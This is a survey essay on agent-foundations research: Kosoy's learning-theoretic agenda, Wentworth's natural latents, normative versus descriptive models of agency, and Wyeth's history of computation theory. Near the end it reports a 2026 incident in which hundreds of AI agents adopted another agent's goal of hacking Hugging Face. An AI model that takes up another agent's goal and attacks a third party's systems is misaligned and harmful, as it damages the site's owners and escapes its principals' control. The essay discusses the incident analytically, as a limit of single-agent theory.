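Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda also aims at a general mathematical theory of agents, but it takes its standard of success from machine learning theory. An ideal result specifies a class of environments, an algorithm, the time the algorithm needs, and a limit on its regret. Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesian bandits has produced results of this kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) also describes a hypothetical application, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI system would reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

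This standard makes irreversible mistakes a central problem. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors on the first day and cannot tell them apart. One door leads to a reward of 1 every day, and the other leads to a place with no rewards that the agent can never leave. Any strategy has at least an even chance of choosing the wrong door in at least one of the two possible worlds. Its expected regret over T days in that world is then at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of order √T. Kosoy calls such mistakes traps. If the environment may contain traps, it is unclear how to define successful learning, and finding the best policy can be intractable even with a handful of simple hypotheses. Theorists can avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible, but people worry about advanced AI partly because it may lead to irreversible mistakes.

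Stating problems mathematically lets other people find errors. Kosoy's article included a conjecture about when a policy determines its utility function. A reader suggested changing the utility only in situations that the best policy never reaches, so that the same policy would still be best. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was false and looked for ways to repair it.

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a way of aligning AI, but thought most of the work was still ahead and didn't know whether it would be finished in time. According to a later note, there are still more problems ready for work than researchers to take them on. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, the group that pursues the agenda, but raised none. Kosoy still announced two papers in the first half of 2025, and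 a paper with Pathak on robust bandits followed in 2026.

One mathematically minded outside reviewer expects the agenda's reputation to rise, because people who hope to automate alignment research seldom think hard about which problems the automated researchers should solve. Another thinks this kind of theory is overrated compared with plans that rely on automation. These views may be compatible, since a list of precise open problems would also help automated researchers.

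### Starting from existing agents

John Wentworth became interested in agency because he wanted to describe organisms, neural networks and markets. He now plans to understand abstraction well enough to find the concepts inside an AI system, choose one that would make a good goal, and redirect the system's planning towards it. *The Plan* (2025) gives two ways of studying which concepts a mind will have.

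One approach starts from physics. When two gas molecules collide, any error in our knowledge of their velocities grows. If each collision multiplies the error by ten, an error in the 20th decimal place makes the prediction useless after about 20 collisions, which takes a few billionths of a second in ordinary air. After that, only information about quantities that the collisions do not change remains useful, namely the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the container. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all have to describe the gas with these quantities. Wentworth's work on natural latents mostly follows this approach. The approach helps identify which variables a law should contain, but not how to derive the law that connects them.

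The other way is to start from minds. Researchers would train different neural networks on data from real physical systems, look for patterns that all the networks represent, and try to find general laws of how training creates these representations. Wentworth regards this approach as much less developed. One of its tools is singular learning theory, which studies how many settings of a network's parameters are nearly as good as the best one. Levine compares simple error functions to show why this matters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², only about 0.008% of the possible settings have an error of 0.0001 or less. If its error is a²b², about 5.6% do, because only the product of a and b has to be close to zero. A learner that weights all settings by how well they fit the data will favour solutions with many good settings around them.

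Whether this also predicts what ordinary training finds is an open question. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps and never reaches most of the possible settings. A reader of *The Plan* pointed out that a solution with 1,000 parts may be practically impossible to learn if the parts are useless until all are in place. If the network can learn it in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time required depends mainly on the largest piece. The solutions training produces may therefore depend on the order in which a network can learn them.

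Biology suggests a similar question about which agents survive. Suppose many gamblers bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that they know lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler who maximises expected money stakes everything on heads every time, and so has a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten bets. One who always stakes a fifth of their money on heads, following the Kelly criterion, gains about 2% per bet in the long run. After many rounds, nearly everyone who still has money will be a cautious gambler, whichever utility function is considered rational.

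A theory of concepts developed this way may generalise from too few examples. Another reader of *The Plan* compared Wentworth with the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few observations to a general theory. The same reader expects concepts such as love and humour, unlike the energy of a gas, to depend on the kind of mind that uses them. If so, an AI system might not have the concepts that Wentworth would need to specify a good goal.

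### Ideal and existing agents

In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, Wentworth explains why people who design agents and people who describe them want different theorems. A designer wants to know that at least one agent has certain desirable properties. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind by constructing a logical inductor. Someone who describes agents wants to know what every agent with certain properties must be like. Richens and Everitt's theorem that competent agents determine a model of their world is an example. A designer's theorem is more valuable if it proves stronger properties, but a descriptive theorem that assumes stronger properties is less useful because it applies to fewer real systems. The properties of a logical inductor, for example, are so strong that theorems about it are little help in describing bacteria or cats.

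MacDermott, who later worked on the measure of goal-directedness, made a similar division in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*. He summarises normative research, which includes decision theory, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, as the search for a version of AIXI that is part of its world. The most ambitious descriptive project would take a physical description of a system, such as the weights of a neural network or a model of every cell in a squirrel, and identify any goals and beliefs the system has.

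Many problems have both a normative and a descriptive version. Normative researchers ask how an agent should choose when a copy of it may make the same choice, while descriptive researchers ask which physical events count as the agent's actions. Similarly, normative researchers ask how an agent can make sure that its successors share its goals, while descriptive researchers ask how far goals actually persist over time. But MacDermott finds no normative counterpart to the problem of identifying which parts of the world are agents. People who study ideal agents can neglect this problem because they start by assuming an agent. Those who study existing agents can neglect logical counterfactuals and trust in successors, which may matter little for describing an animal but a great deal for designing a system that can rewrite itself.

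The two sides also differ in what they can offer engineers. Some normative researchers hoped to understand the ideal well enough to build a safe AI system by hand. MacDermott thought this hope had faded because ordinary machine learning was advancing too quickly. A theory for inferring goals from a network's weights would apply to the systems companies build, but no such theory exists yet.

One commenter preferred to study intelligent systems in general, arguing that systems such as the language models of early 2023 were not well described as agents. This objection is somewhat weaker now because, as Levine notes, the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, while their successors browse the web, run programs and carry out complex projects.

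### Four levels of computation

We can place the research on agents at the four levels of computation from the previous section. The table illustrates each level with a question about chess.

| Level | A question about chess | Research on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computable at all | Can any program play perfectly? Yes, by searching the whole tree. | MIRI's agenda of 2014, logical induction |
| Complexity classes | How fast does the time for perfect play grow with the size of the board? Roughly exponentially. | Kosoy's agenda |
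| Tractable in our universe | Could a physical computer search the whole tree? No. | Wentworth's study of physical systems |
| Actual machines | What will this program play on this laptop within a minute? | Bounded optimality, studies of trained networks |

AIXI is slightly above the top level because no program can compute it. Each lower level adds detail, and the results from the levels above it remain true.

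At the third level, the definition depends only on very general facts about our universe. Polynomial time, for example, could also be the right standard in universes with quite different physical laws. Wentworth's argument about gases similarly requires that collisions amplify errors and conserve total energy, but it doesn't require the exact laws of our universe. His theorem that natural latents translate between models belongs at a higher level, because it follows from probability theory alone. Only the claim that the real world contains many natural latents depends on physics.

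A theorem about what no single program can do for inputs of every length can mislead people about a machine that only has to handle inputs up to a certain size, because it may not limit that machine. For example, no program can determine for every program whether it halts. But there are only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits, so there is a finite table that correctly lists whether each one halts, and a machine containing this table could look up the answer. Wyeth uses a similar example in *Paradigms for computation* to explain why he thinks of a trained language model as more like a huge circuit than a Turing machine.

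### Theories that became irrelevant

Wyeth considers the history of computer science a warning against relying on one way of thinking about computation. Early theorists studied what programs can do in principle, which is called recursion theory. Gödel had shown that if a program can list a set of axioms and the axioms are consistent, they leave some truths of arithmetic unproved. The physicist Roger Penrose argued from this that mathematical understanding must be something other than computation. If mathematicians found truths by following a procedure that they knew to be sound, Gödel's method would give them a sentence that they could see was true but that the procedure could not establish. Penrose concluded that they do not follow any "knowably sound calculation procedure".

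Gödel's theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because a machine need not follow such a procedure either. Like a person, it can make mistakes, correct some of them, and adopt new axioms in response to what it observes. Wyeth thinks it is too early to call Penrose empirically refuted, but expects that to change as computers get better at mathematics. An AI model has already found the gap in Critch's proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

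Wyeth looked for the assumption that had misled people. He first suspected that logicians imagined program inputs as small and tidy, but Turing's universal machine already accepted whole programs as input. He now thinks the main problem was that logicians rarely studied learning, or programs that usually succeed but sometimes fail. Their theorems remained true but hardly applied to the AI systems that researchers built.

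Computational learning theory corrected this. It deals with programs that learn from examples and probably make few errors. A typical theorem concerns a learner that chooses from N hypotheses one that fits all of m training examples. With 99% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(ln N + ln 100) / m.

For 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 1.2%. But a neural network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million examples, the bound is about 2,200%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Levine adds that large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random, so counting parameters cannot explain why networks usually do well on new data. Language models raise a further difficulty because training produces a system that itself learns from the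 text it receives.

According to Wyeth, we should judge a way of thinking partly by whether it leads to good ideas, not only by whether its theorems are correct. To find its weak points, he suggests imagining how it might fail in the real world and working back to the assumption responsible. We can try this on the theory of a single ideal agent with a fixed utility function. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The theory can describe each agent once it has the goal, but it doesn't explain how goals spread between agents.

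Wyeth's history is less helpful for deciding what to study next. He is not sure how anyone could have predicted these failures. He expects people may increasingly describe AI systems by the best possible performance on whatever their training rewarded. But such a description does not explain how training works, and it may be wrong about systems that end up pursuing something else.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

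Alex Altair compares agent foundations with Newton's mechanics as well as with computation. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he starts with optimisation, in which something steers a system towards a small set of its possible states. He tests definitions on simple cases, such as a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. He uses the mathematics of systems that change over time to describe an agent as part of its surroundings. He leaves out most questions about machine learning, the brain and game theory. When a reader asked how he would know whether he was making progress, another reader replied that Einstein took about ten years to turn his first puzzle about light into a theory.

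Altair's research group, Dovetail, also supports fellows with other interests, including Robert Adragna, who studies the assumptions behind Wentworth's theory of concepts. Any data set may contain an enormous number of natural latents. With pictures of ten dogs, for example, there are 1,023 ways to choose a group of one or more dogs, and the dogs in each group may have something in common. Adragna asks which of these possible concepts an advanced AI system would learn, which can't be determined from a theory that only lists the candidates.

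Other researchers continue to work on AIXI. Dellago announced the launch of AIXI Labs, which aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would be dangerous and to develop safeguards based on AIXI. Dellago also advertised a five-day conference on agent foundations for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026. The field is evidently still small enough that a few people's choice of comparison can affect much of its research.

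In his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine tries to make the field larger. He organises the problems by branch of mathematics rather than recommending one comparison, so that logicians can work on cooperation between programs and geometers on the solutions that training finds. He groups the aims of this research under three properties: people should be able to understand an AI system's internal concepts, change its behaviour predictably, and rely on it to work with humans and other AI systems for good outcomes. He expects mathematicians can define and measure these properties, though with great effort. This approach makes it easier for newcomers to start, and the problems would not all become worthless if one comparison failed. But progress on separate problems may not produce a theory of agency, and Levine says many safety researchers feel the three properties leave out something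 essential.

MIRI instead made public communication and policy its priorities in 2024, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with the agenda that Soares had written with Fallenstein, because if the theory has to come before the technology and is not ready, the technology has to be delayed. Altair likewise thinks that one more person would usually do more good by slowing AI development than by joining his field, although he considers himself better suited to theory. Levine writes that the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems until there is a sound science of AI, and notes that a bill to ban superintelligence is before the British House of Commons.
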